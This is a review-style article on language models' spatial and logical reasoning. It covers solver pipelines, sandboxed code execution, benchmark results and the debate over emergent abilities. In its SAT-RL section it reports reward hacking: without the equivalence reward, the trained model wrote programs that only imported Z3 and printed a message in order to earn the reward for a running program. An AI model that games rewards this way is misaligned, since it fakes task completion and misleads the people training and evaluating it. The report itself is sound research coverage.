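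On ProofWriter, the models scored between 26% and 69% with only a few examples in the prompt. Training raised their scores to between 93% and 98%. All four models also improved on FOLIO, but none got above 41%, and at least a third of their translations still didn't run. So the training taught them to translate ProofWriter's short, regular sentences, but this skill carried over only partly to natural prose.

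Thatikonda and colleagues also had the model translate in two separate runs, first listing the predicates it needs and then writing the formulas. This usually changed accuracy by only a few points, but it raised Qwen3-4B's score on PrOntoQA from 51.6% to 64.4%.

*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026), from October, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write programs for solvers, run them and read the results. The training puzzles come from SAT-Bench, where a generator makes a random formula from yes-or-no variables and a language model puts it into words. The model being trained must decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1. The right format and a program that runs also earn small rewards.

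The model earns another full point if its formula is logically equivalent to the original one. The solver Z3 checks this by looking for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the translation is right. This reward targets translations that run but mean something else, an error that the repair loop in *Logic-LM* can't detect.

SAT-RL raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SAT-Bench from 14.1% to 97.2%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% without this training. The starting score is misleading. It is below the 50% expected from guessing because the untrained model seldom gave its answer in the required format. A fairer baseline is the 83.5% that the same model scored when trained to use tools but not rewarded for good formulas. On Enigmata, a collection of other puzzles, the model scored 33.9% before training, 47.9% after training without the formula reward, and 59.9%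 after SAT-RL.

Removing only the reward for equivalence lowered accuracy on SAT-Bench to 91.2% and the share of correct formulas from 94.0% to 80.6%. Sun and Meel found that the model had started to write programs that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for a program that runs. The equivalence check needs the original formula, so it works for generated puzzles but not for ordinary text.

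### Checking one step at a time

Canoğlu and Qara's system, from November 2026, doesn't require the whole problem to be translated correctly. It works in three stages:

1. The language model writes a proof in English, naming the sentences that support each step, and gives a verdict.
2. Prover9 checks each step separately, using a translation of only that step and its supports. The system keeps the steps that pass.
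3. If the model's verdict was "true" or "false", it stands. If it was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement or its opposite from the original text and the steps that passed.

The third stage targets the models' most common mistake, which is answering "uncertain" when the statement can be proved true or false. On the problem about Bob, Grok 4.3 worked out that he is smart but answered "uncertain" because it found no connection between him and green. The prover then showed that the statement is false. On ProverQA problems with a definite answer, the five models tested answered "uncertain" 47% of the time and gave the opposite answer only 1.4% of the time. The steps in their proofs were usually sound, but the proofs were too short.

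These are average scores for the five models, all fairly small or inexpensive ones:

| | Chain-of-thought | Whole problem translated | Logic-LM | Step-by-step hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA, 6–9 steps | 65.0% | 71.5% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 81.6% | 96.8% |

Across all datasets, the third stage corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. The step-by-step checking contributed less than the design suggests. When the prover used only the original text in the third stage, without the checked steps, the hybrid still scored 86.9% on FOLIO and 77.0% on ProverQA. Most of the gain came from calling the prover whenever the model gave up.

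GPT-5 Nano's results on ProofWriter show how much the details of a pipeline matter. The model scored 45.0% with a solver in Wang and colleagues' test, but 99.1% when Canoğlu and Qara had it translate whole problems. They ran it at high reasoning effort, with a different prompt and solver, and allowed one retry. Their sample also included shorter proofs, but that can't explain such a large difference.

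### Difficulties that a grid avoids

A translator for StepGame chooses from a fixed list of directions, but a translator for deduction problems has to invent predicates and use them consistently. In one ProverQA problem about a snake named Forest, GPT-5 Nano wrote one rule for anything that is a Snake and another for Forest as a CarnivorousSnake. None of the formulas connected the two predicates or included the fact that Forest was a snake, so the prover couldn't finish a proof that a reader would find easy.

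Mistranslating small words also causes errors. Another problem has a rule about anyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults", which in ProverQA means one but not both. The translation allowed both, which made the premises contradict each other. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover proved that a woman named Michelle is creative, although the official answer is that this is false.

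Such contradictions caused 41 of the 52 wrong answers that the hybrid's third stage produced. On StepGame, a contradiction puts a letter in two places and produces several answers. Here the system returns only "true", because it tries to prove the statement before its opposite. A separate check would catch these contradictions. Canoğlu and Qara calculate that it would raise the share of correct repairs on ProverQA from 78% to 96% but lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points, because many of the unfounded proofs happened to give the right answer.

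The prover also lacks ordinary knowledge, such as that Harry is a person, while language models sometimes use knowledge that the test excludes. In one ProofWriter puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out that Bob was green and concluded that he wasn't white, but people in these puzzles can be two colours at once. In one FOLIO problem, the model is told that Beijing is in northern China and has to decide whether it is in southern China. One model answered "false", as most people would, but the official answer is "uncertain" because no premise rules out a city being in both. FOLIO therefore penalises assuming an unstated rule about north and south, although StepGame requires readers to assume an unstated rule about distances.

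## Models that write and run their own programs

In most solver pipelines, people chose the solver and wrote at least some of its rules. Current language models can do both themselves. They write a program, usually in Python, run it in a *sandbox* (an isolated computer), read the output and continue. This adds less on tasks where the same models already do well by reasoning in writing alone, and they now do very well that way on some tasks.

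### Up to 200 moves and turns

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a text-only benchmark from October 2025, describes a square board with a few "particles" on it. The board and the particles can each move one step forward, backward, left or right, or turn counterclockwise by a multiple of 90 degrees. When the board moves or turns, the particles on it do too. After 10 to 200 of these actions, the model must say where something is or which way it faces.

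In the published sample, particle P1 starts at (1.5, 2.5) on a five-by-five board, facing south. It moves backward one unit, which takes it north to (1.5, 3.5), still facing south. Later the whole board turns by 180 degrees, which leaves P1 at (3.5, 1.5), facing north. Both new positions assume that y grows northward and that the board turns about its centre.

The actions are listed in order, so the model doesn't have to find the chain that links them, as it does in a shuffled StepGame story. But it can't just add up the moves, because the direction of "forward" depends on every turn so far.

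| Model | Score on 330 questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 85% |
| o3 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45% |
| o3-mini | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% |
| o4-mini | 15% |
| GPT-5-chat | 15% |

A score of 15% is probably close to guessing. Two of the five question types ask for a direction, which has four possible answers, so if the types are equally common, guessing on those two alone would give an overall score of 10%. GPT-5-chat, which answers without long reasoning, scored 59 points below the reasoning version of GPT-5. The low scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to explain, since both are reasoning models and the older o3-mini did much better. Those low scores may reflect the test settings.

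GPT-5.4 got about three questions wrong. If the five story lengths (10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 actions) are equally common, the benchmark contains about 25,000 actions, so the model made about one harmful mistake per 8,000 actions. GPT-3 made about one per 1,250 steps when it translated StepGame for a solver. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because many of the actions don't affect the answer. Still, GPT-5.4 got its result without running code, an option that Snorkel AI lists as still to be explored. For a long calculation given in order, written reasoning can now be nearly as reliable as a program.

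### Paths that have to obey rules

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on a task that requires planning. Its benchmark, Spatial-Gym, has 500 test puzzles modelled on the video game *The Witness*. The model draws a path along the lines of a grid from a start point to an end point, and the path must not cross itself. The path can divide the grid into regions, and symbols in the cells set conditions on those regions.

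One small puzzle has two yellow stars in the top two cells and two black stars in the bottom two. Each star must share its region with exactly one other symbol of its colour. The line starts on the left edge and ends in the middle of the bottom edge. Following the outer edge round the corner works because all four stars stay in one region. Cutting through the middle of the grid takes the same number of moves, but it separates the lower left cell from the rest, so the black star there has no other black symbol in its region.

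People solved 98.0% of the puzzles. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 16.0% when it chose one move at a time and 21.6% when it wrote the whole path in one response. Reaching the end point is easy. A simple program that takes the shortest path and ignores the symbols always gets there, but it solves only 6.4% of the puzzles.

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that models fail to put more effort into harder puzzles, but this depends on how one measures effort. When models wrote the whole path at once, they used barely more tokens on hard puzzles than on easy ones, whereas people took up to 13 times as long. When models moved one step at a time, they did use more tokens on harder puzzles, but their paths hardly got longer, even though the correct paths did. The models apparently didn't use the extra tokens to find the detours that the rules required.

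The largest of these models has about 120 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model, so 16% is not the limit of what models could do in 2026. They also had no tools, and tools would have made a large difference. The puzzle generator solves every puzzle by trying all valid paths, and a model that could write and run the same search wouldn't have to plan a path itself.

### The parts of a program

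Researchers have had models write code as part of their reasoning since 2022, when a method called Program-of-Thought passed the calculations in a problem to an interpreter. For the story about A, B, C and D, a model could write this:

```
moves = {"right": (1, 0), "above": (0, 1), "upper left": (-1, 1)}
facts = [("B", "right", "A"), ("C", "above", "B"), ("D", "upper left", "C")]
place = {"A": (0, 0)}
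while "D" not in place:
    for new, direction, old in facts:
        if old in place:
            x, y = place[old]
            dx, dy = moves[direction]
            place[new] = (x + dx, y + dy)
print(place["D"])
```

The program prints (0, 2), which is directly above A. In 2023, GPT-3 supplied only the translation, which here is the list of facts, and Yang and colleagues wrote the equivalents of the table of moves and the loop by hand. A model that writes all three parts also has to choose how long each move is. Here every move is one square long, and the program follows that convention whether or not the story supports it.

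*Figure It Out* (2025) argues that methods like Program-of-Thought leave the intermediate states implicit, so errors build up in geometry problems. This criticism is fair when a model uses code only for arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to the program above, which stores the location of every letter.

### Logic puzzles with a sandbox

*HyperLogic* (2026), from Fudan University and Tencent, compared seven leading models with and without a sandbox. Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote short problems in Chinese, and AI agents rewrote them with more and more interlocking conditions. The 100 hardest problems are each about 8,700 characters long. Two models then translated every problem into formal constraints, solvers computed the answers, and a human expert settled the disagreements.

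| Model | No tools | Sandbox | Sandbox and modelling library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |

The sandbox raised every model's score by 16.7 to 40.1 percentage points. The gains were this high partly because the team deliberately made these puzzles too large to work through in writing.

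Mistakes on an easier set of puzzles, which the models answered without tools, suggest that code helps because a program can go through every combination without skipping any. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors came from overlooking possible cases or including impossible ones, and only 12% to 26% came from misreading a rule. Six of the seven models overlooked possible cases at least twice as often as they included impossible ones. Most of the weaker models on *QSTRBench* also tended to omit more than they wrongly added when listing possible relations.

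Most of the models' programs were plain Python that typically tried each combination and discarded those that broke a rule. Only GPT-5.6 Sol used an existing logic solver in about half of its attempts. Access to a sandbox therefore doesn't by itself lead a model to build a pipeline like those of 2023.

The modelling library provides commands for stating variables, constraints and questions, which it passes to suitable solvers. With access to it, five models improved and two got worse, but the changes for Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 were under two points, less than the variation between runs. Doubao gained almost eight points, although only 8% of its programs used the library. The manual seems to have led it to use solvers more often, because the share of its programs that imported some other solver rose from 18% to 52%. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the library most, in 62% of its programs,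 and lost six points.

Even the best result left 43% of the puzzles unsolved. The search depends on the constraints the model wrote, and a model can make many mistakes when translating 8,700 characters of conditions. The models did worst, at 15.3% on average, when they had to find a smallest set of conditions that contradict one another.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also produced the translations behind the official answers, so if they repeated a misreading that is in the answer key, it would be marked correct. The expert's review makes this less likely, and Kimi K3, which wasn't used to produce the answers, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with the sandbox.

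### Where Python helps with shapes

The puzzles in *HyperLogic* are not spatial, but Vira and Harris (2026) made a similar comparison in *Spatial Competence Benchmark* on 22 kinds of spatial task with 285 subtasks. Models had to return coordinates, lists of edges or sequences of actions, which a program checked. The tools were a Python interpreter and web search.

| Task type | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
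|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring structure from rules | 49.3% → 56.0% | 81.3% → 74.6% | 74.7% → 70.7% |
| Constructing objects | 30.2% → 34.5% | 51.4% → 63.7% | 51.9% → 66.9% |
| Planning actions | 27.5% → 19.7% | 39.0% → 62.6% | 50.0% → 41.7% |
| All tasks | 34.9% → 38.1% | 57.6% → 66.4% | 57.6% → 64.4% |

The arrows run from the score without tools to the score with them. Construction was the only type of task on which all three models improved with tools. The largest shared gain was on a task that asks for the Delaunay triangulation of a set of points, which joins them into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The models scored 4% to 16% without tools and 40% to 64% with them, because a standard library can compute the answer in one call.

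The losses are less certain, because each model had one attempt at each subtask. Gemini's drop on inferring structure comes from five subtasks of a single task, and GPT-5.2's from three subtasks in total. Most of Gemini's gain on planning comes from one game, Hyper-Snake, where its score rose from 36% to 96%. The other two models lost more than 11 points on that game, so having Python available evidently doesn't ensure that a model writes the right program.

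On another planning task, all three models scored zero with and without tools. They had to level terrain with a series of blasts, but they couldn't query the simulation that determined each blast's effect. To predict the effects with their own programs, they would have needed to know the simulation's rules.

Without tools, Sonnet and Gemini most often failed by producing a wrong answer whose individual parts were correct, such as a square correctly cut by two lines but into pieces of the wrong shapes. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests on more than 3,800 text descriptions of scenes. With tools, Sonnet made this kind of error less often, but it remained common in all three models.

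### GPT-6 Astra and other recent models

SnorkelSpatial's archived leaderboard has no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, and neither *HyperLogic* nor Vira and Harris tested any of them. Much of what people have said about Astra's spatial ability is based on other kinds of test.

In September 2026 Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that Astra had closed the gap. Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026), a Chinese news report, connects the remark with a post from the same morning by an independent researcher. Astra had done almost perfectly on the researcher's own set of spatial problems, and he concluded that language models no longer had trouble with vision. His test, which apparently used images, provides little evidence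 about spatial reasoning over stories in text.

Models have also improved rapidly on other image tests but still don't match people. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), Astra finds the mistake in a photograph of badly assembled furniture about 80% of the time, while the best model of November 2025 did so 28% of the time.

Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* tests fairly recent models on 80 text questions about three-dimensional scenes. GPT-5.5 led with 93.8%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. All five of GPT-5.5's mistakes were among the 12 questions on vector methods. Many of those questions require a short sequence of operations, in effect a small program, which the scorer runs on test cases.

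All 16 models failed to write the operations for a step to the left. They typically multiplied two vectors in the wrong order and got a step to the right. Some other answers failed because they left out a required operation or didn't follow the expected format, so not every lost mark reflects a spatial error. Extra reasoning hadn't improved scores in earlier runs. Snap suggests that longer reasoning can't correct an answer that starts from the wrong convention. This would also apply to StepGame, whose grid is unstated.

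### One system or two

A model that runs its own code divides the work much as the 2023 pipelines did, usually with a Python interpreter instead of the logic solver. It is a neuro-symbolic system under a broad definition of the term.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, and he sees recent models as proof that he was right. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) responds to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus says the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works.

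Astra's shorthand is weaker evidence for his position than a program would be. If the model itself reads and updates the notes, they are closer to a very compact chain-of-thought, and no interpreter guarantees the next step. Tycho, an agent by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, is a clearer case. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, it can have an executable model of a game built, test that model against what happens in play, and use it to plan. Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games.

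Self-written programs are arguably something new because people no longer write the rules. This saves a lot of work but removes a safeguard. Once a person had checked Yang and colleagues' StepGame rules, they were right for every story. A model may write new rules for each question, and reversing "left" in the table of moves would do as much damage as mistranslating a sentence. Neither mistake would produce an error message.

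The claim that language models lag behind neuro-symbolic systems therefore needs rewording. In 2023 it was based on comparing GPT-3 alone with GPT-3 plus a solver and handwritten rules, which were clearly different systems. The claim still makes sense for a model that can't run code. But a model with a sandbox can write and run its own rules, so it fits both categories. Researchers can measure how much the same model gains from running code and whether its rules are as good as a person's.

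*HyperLogic* measured the gain from running code, as did Vira and Harris. There is less evidence about the quality of the models' rules, because the models that outperformed a handwritten program in Higuera Ruiz and colleagues' study had example answers to check their rules against.

The software around a model also affects its score, even when it adds no solver. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. A model's score therefore means little without the test conditions. On the hardest *HyperLogic* puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% or 40%, depending on whether it could run a program.

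## What the gaps show about emergent reasoning

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and nobody programmed them to combine spatial relations. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning appears as a by-product when the models get large enough. Both sides have cited spatial tests. Some large models suddenly succeeded where smaller ones had scored no better than chance, but models of the same period failed on chains of ten relations.

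### An ability that appears with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. As the computing power used in training increases, scores stay at the level of random guessing over a wide range and then climb well above it. Extrapolating from the small models would therefore fail to predict the ability.

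One of the eight main examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is spatial. Patel and Pavlick designed the task, in which a model has to learn how concepts such as compass directions apply to a small world drawn as a grid of text. Only the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did better than guessing, so the jump in performance on this task depends on a single model.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA only at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data and a better design. Size is therefore only a rough measure of whatever produces these abilities.

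### What an all-or-nothing score hides

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps result from how researchers score answers. If an answer counts only when every part is right, steady improvement on the parts can look like a sudden jump in the overall score.

Ten-hop questions show the effect. Suppose three models, each larger than the last, get a single step right with probability 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. If their mistakes are independent and any mistake spoils the answer, the compounding formula gives:

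| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The middle column rises gradually, while the last column rises from near failure to near mastery. The 0.11 in the first row is the score expected from random guessing among StepGame's nine possible answers. A researcher who looks only at final answers therefore could not distinguish a model that gets 80% of steps right from one that guesses without using the story.

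Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models of several sizes add four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they counted how many symbols in the same answers were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so they also generated many more questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

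They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, so a small shift in probability can change the score from 0 to 1. The researchers also created such jumps on purpose. Networks that classify handwritten digits improve smoothly with size, but they seemed to gain a new ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit for a set of digits only if the network classified every one correctly.

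None of this rules out emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some of the claimed cases are probably mirages. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement, and they found such improvement among smaller models on six tasks where accuracy was still flat.

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes more useful than a graded one. Someone who asks where D is gains little from a model that gets nine out of ten steps right and then gives the wrong direction. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. Graded scores are more useful for predicting what the next model will do, while all-or-nothing scores are more useful for deciding whether to rely on the current one.

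### Jumps that remain

Some sudden improvements in performance still appear when continuous measures replace accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the results of two large exams, MMLU and C-Eval, given to models at successive points in their training. It compares accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

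This conflicts with one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both could be right. Measuring progress by loss instead of size would also help explain how a well-trained PaLM could outperform larger models.

Some abilities are truly absent in networks below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Following the links of a shuffled story probably has a similar limit, though a model can get round it by writing out its steps. The retrieval result doesn't show that a lack of layers caused any of the published jumps.

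*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too, with several continuous measures shifting at the same time. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

### In-context learning as the explanation

Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute many emergent abilities to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) summarises their argument, which draws on about 1,000 experiments. Lu and colleagues compared the tasks that models can do after seeing examples with the tasks that instruction-tuned models, which have extra training on requests paired with good responses, can do without examples. The two sets overlapped heavily, so they infer a common mechanism. On their account, in-context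 learning gets more powerful as models grow, until it is powerful enough for a particular task.

The overlap is indirect evidence, since both sets could simply contain the easier tasks. Attributing success to in-context learning also leaves open the main question about spatial reasoning, which is whether a model that reads five solved stories and then correctly combines ten relations in a new one has worked out how to add the offsets. GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt and still failed most StepGame questions with three or more hops, so its in-context learning wasn't enough for that task. The experiments predate reasoning models, which also learn from being rewarded for correct answers.

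### From failure on long chains to a missing rule

A common sceptical argument from spatial tests can be put like this:

1. Language models fail on long chains of relations.
2. Anyone who has the rule for composing relations can apply it to a chain of any length.
3. Therefore, language models don't have the rule.

Whether models fail on long chains depends on when they were released and how they are tested. GPT-3 got only about a third of three-hop questions right, o4-mini got half of ten-step questions right, and GPT-5.4 came close to a perfect score on sequences of up to 200 moves and turns. However, GPT-5.4's sequences were in order. On the shuffled 100-step stories in DecompSR, the scores of every model that McPheat and colleagues tested fell towards the guess rate, but those models were from 2024 and 2025. Anyone claiming that the best models of late 2026 also fail on long chains would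 need their scores on the same stories.

The claim about the rule is flawed because knowing a rule doesn't guarantee carrying it out perfectly. For example, a person who knows how to add can still make a mistake when adding a hundred numbers.

People do get worse on larger spatial problems, although the closest evidence involves pictures. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), the task is to find the one labelled object that someone has altered between two views of a scene. People chose correctly 86.5% of the time with 5 to 10 labels and 78.5% with 21 to 26. A lucky guess is also less likely with more labels, which may explain a little of the drop, and spotting an altered object isn't the same as combining relations. A better comparison would have people answer 50-step stories both in their heads, roughly as a model does when it replies with a single word,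 and with a pencil, roughly as a reasoning model does.

A missing rule should also produce a different pattern of errors from occasional mistakes in applying it. A model that can't compose relations should fail as soon as it has to combine several, even if they come in a convenient order. If a model has the rule but makes mistakes, its accuracy should decline gradually as relations are added, and should be lower when there is more to keep track of.

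By this standard, o4-mini had learned the rule. With the sentences in order, its score fell only from 80% at ten steps to 69% at 50, or about one more harmful mistake for every 270 extra steps. It scored much lower on shuffled stories, mostly because it failed to find the next link.

GPT-4o is a less clear case. It did badly even on ordered ten-step stories when it answered in a few words. It did well on StepGame's ten-relation questions when it wrote out its steps, but the prompt had told it how to add the offsets. These results show that it could follow the rule, but not whether it would have found the rule by itself.

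Some models don't reliably apply the rule under some conditions, but that doesn't support the sceptic's general claim that language models can't reason.

### From high scores to general reasoning

The opposite argument is that a model must have a general ability to reason to score so high on spatial tests. The tests with invented direction words weaken this argument, since they cut GPT-4o's score on single relations from 99% to 37% and roughly halved o4-mini's.

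Whatever their cause, these failures show that a near-perfect score can depend heavily on familiar vocabulary. But o4-mini still scored 51% on one-step questions, four times the guess rate, so familiar vocabulary can't fully explain its success.

Scores on one spatial skill are also a poor guide to others. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, built a benchmark called SPACE from classic experiments on people and animals, with most tasks in both text and image versions. The strongest models scored near chance on mental rotation, imagining a scene from another position and completing mazes, but did much better on some tests of attention and spatial memory, especially when the material was an array of characters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn against assuming that a system with one skill has the related skills a person would have.

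### Spatial information inside two small models

Test scores can't show whether a model builds an internal layout or relies on patterns in the wording. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for layouts inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from 2024. It used three kinds of question: where one object is relative to another, which way someone faces after a series of turns, and where a point ends up after moves, reflections and rotations. The models had to choose an answer from A to D without first writing any steps.

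The main tool was a *linear probe*, which uses a weighted sum of the network's *activations* (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) to predict a quantity such as how far one object is to the left of another. R² measures how good the predictions are, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, R² for relative position peaked at 0.37 in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the end of the network. For the final position of a moving point, the paper gives the peak as about 0.25 in one place and 0.40 in another. So these activations contain some spatial information, but they are far from a precise map.

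The probes found essentially no information about the direction someone faces after several turns. Qwen answered 23% to 28% of these questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give, and its wrong answers tended to be common words such as "north" and "east". The sceptical conclusion seems right for this task, at least for a small model that has to answer immediately.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether Qwen used this information, An and colleagues ran the model on a series of moves and then on a copy with one move changed, for example from left to right. They copied the activations of one layer from the second run into the first. The answer shifted towards the position in the changed version, most strongly for layers 14 to 18. They also switched off the parts of the activations that responded most to spatial content. Accuracy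 on these questions fell by 14.5%, while switching off unrelated parts had almost no effect.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that spatial information in the middle layers partly causes the answers. The copying experiment is the weaker of the two because the copied activations include everything the model has encoded about the changed story, not just the position. An and colleagues also report a 29% drop on the questions about turns, but this is weak evidence because the model was already close to chance on those questions.

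They interpret the weak signal in the last layers as a sign that the model makes poor use of its spatial information. A simpler possibility is that the last layers have to produce a letter from A to D, and the model no longer needs the coordinates once it has selected one.

Llama's results show that scores can be misleading. It got at most 4% of the questions right, far below the rate expected from guessing, presumably because it didn't answer in the expected form. Yet the probes found about as much information about position in Llama as in Qwen. Many wrong answers about relations were also right on one axis, but all-or-nothing scoring counts them as completely wrong.

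The experiments give little evidence of a single general map. Different kinds of question shared only 12% to 18% of the spatial features the researchers identified. An and colleagues suggest that writing out steps may help by preserving intermediate positions, but they didn't test this, and larger models may work differently.

### Do true steps go with correct answers?

Written steps are easier to inspect than activations. In *SymboUQ*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four small open models answer spatial questions by listing claims and then stating a conclusion. A program then compared each claim with the story and the earlier claims.

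In one of their examples, A is above B, B is to the right of C, and D is near E. The program handles the following claims differently:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A is to the upper right of C | Follows | The first two facts imply it |
| D is near C | Unknown | The story neither implies it nor rules it out |
| A is to the upper left of C | Contradicted | A must be to the right of C |
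| Conclusion: A is to the upper left of C | Can't be evaluated | An earlier claim has already made the list inconsistent |

The last row keeps the program from counting one mistake twice.

Yu and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well such checks predict a correct final answer. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With Mistral-7B on StepGame, a fixed score based on the rule checks reached 0.77, while measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words reached only 0.42 to 0.57. The truth of the steps therefore predicted a correct answer much better than the model's apparent confidence did.

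On two benchmarks with freer language, SpartQA and SpaRTUN, the same rule checks scored 0.49 and 0.45. These scores don't show that the steps were irrelevant, because the program often had few confirmed claims to use. Across the four models, it could confirm 47% of the claims it parsed on StepGame but only 17% on SpartQA. Combining the rule checks with the models' activations and word probabilities raised Mistral's scores to between 0.66 and 0.84 on all five benchmarks, after tuning on 300 answers from each benchmark labeled correct or incorrect.

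The program also lacks StepGame's unstated rule that every move is one square long. It requires only that something "to the right" be at least one unit to the right. In the story about A, B, C and D, it would therefore mark the official answer, "above", as unknown. The checks might predict StepGame answers even better if they included this rule.

An easy story makes both true claims in the steps and a correct answer more likely, so the two can occur together even if the steps don't produce the answer. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes, much as An and colleagues did with activations.

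### How long a verdict lasts

Conclusions about what models can't do have often quickly become outdated. In 2020, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, after seeing one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Two years later, as Wei and colleagues point out, the largest PaLM model, with about three times as many parameters, did better than guessing without any major change in architecture.

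In 2025, Ramakrishnan and colleagues opened their abstract by answering "Not yet" to the question of whether spatial cognition emerges in leading models. Two tests from 2026 suggest different updates to that answer. Both use images, so neither is direct evidence about stories in text.

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether a model can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. When the test came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 was among the leaders with 0.362. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score.

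That tie is less decisive than it looks, partly because the human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. Half of the mark depends on which rooms connect to which. The scoring also ignores rotations and reflections, so a plan that swapped left and right throughout would lose no marks, although telling left from right is much of what StepGame tests.

The other test, from October 2026, shows a large gap between people and models. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave both four views of a room and asked them to pick out the one view in which something in the room had changed. People were right 83.3% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of the six models tested, was right 39.7% of the time. Gemini 4 was not tested.

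| What changed in the room | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped places | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| An object's identity or appearance | 97.0% | 83.2% |
| The whole room was mirrored | 95.1% | 64.4% |
| An object disappeared | 98.0% | 61.4% |
| An object moved | 71.6% | 27.2% |
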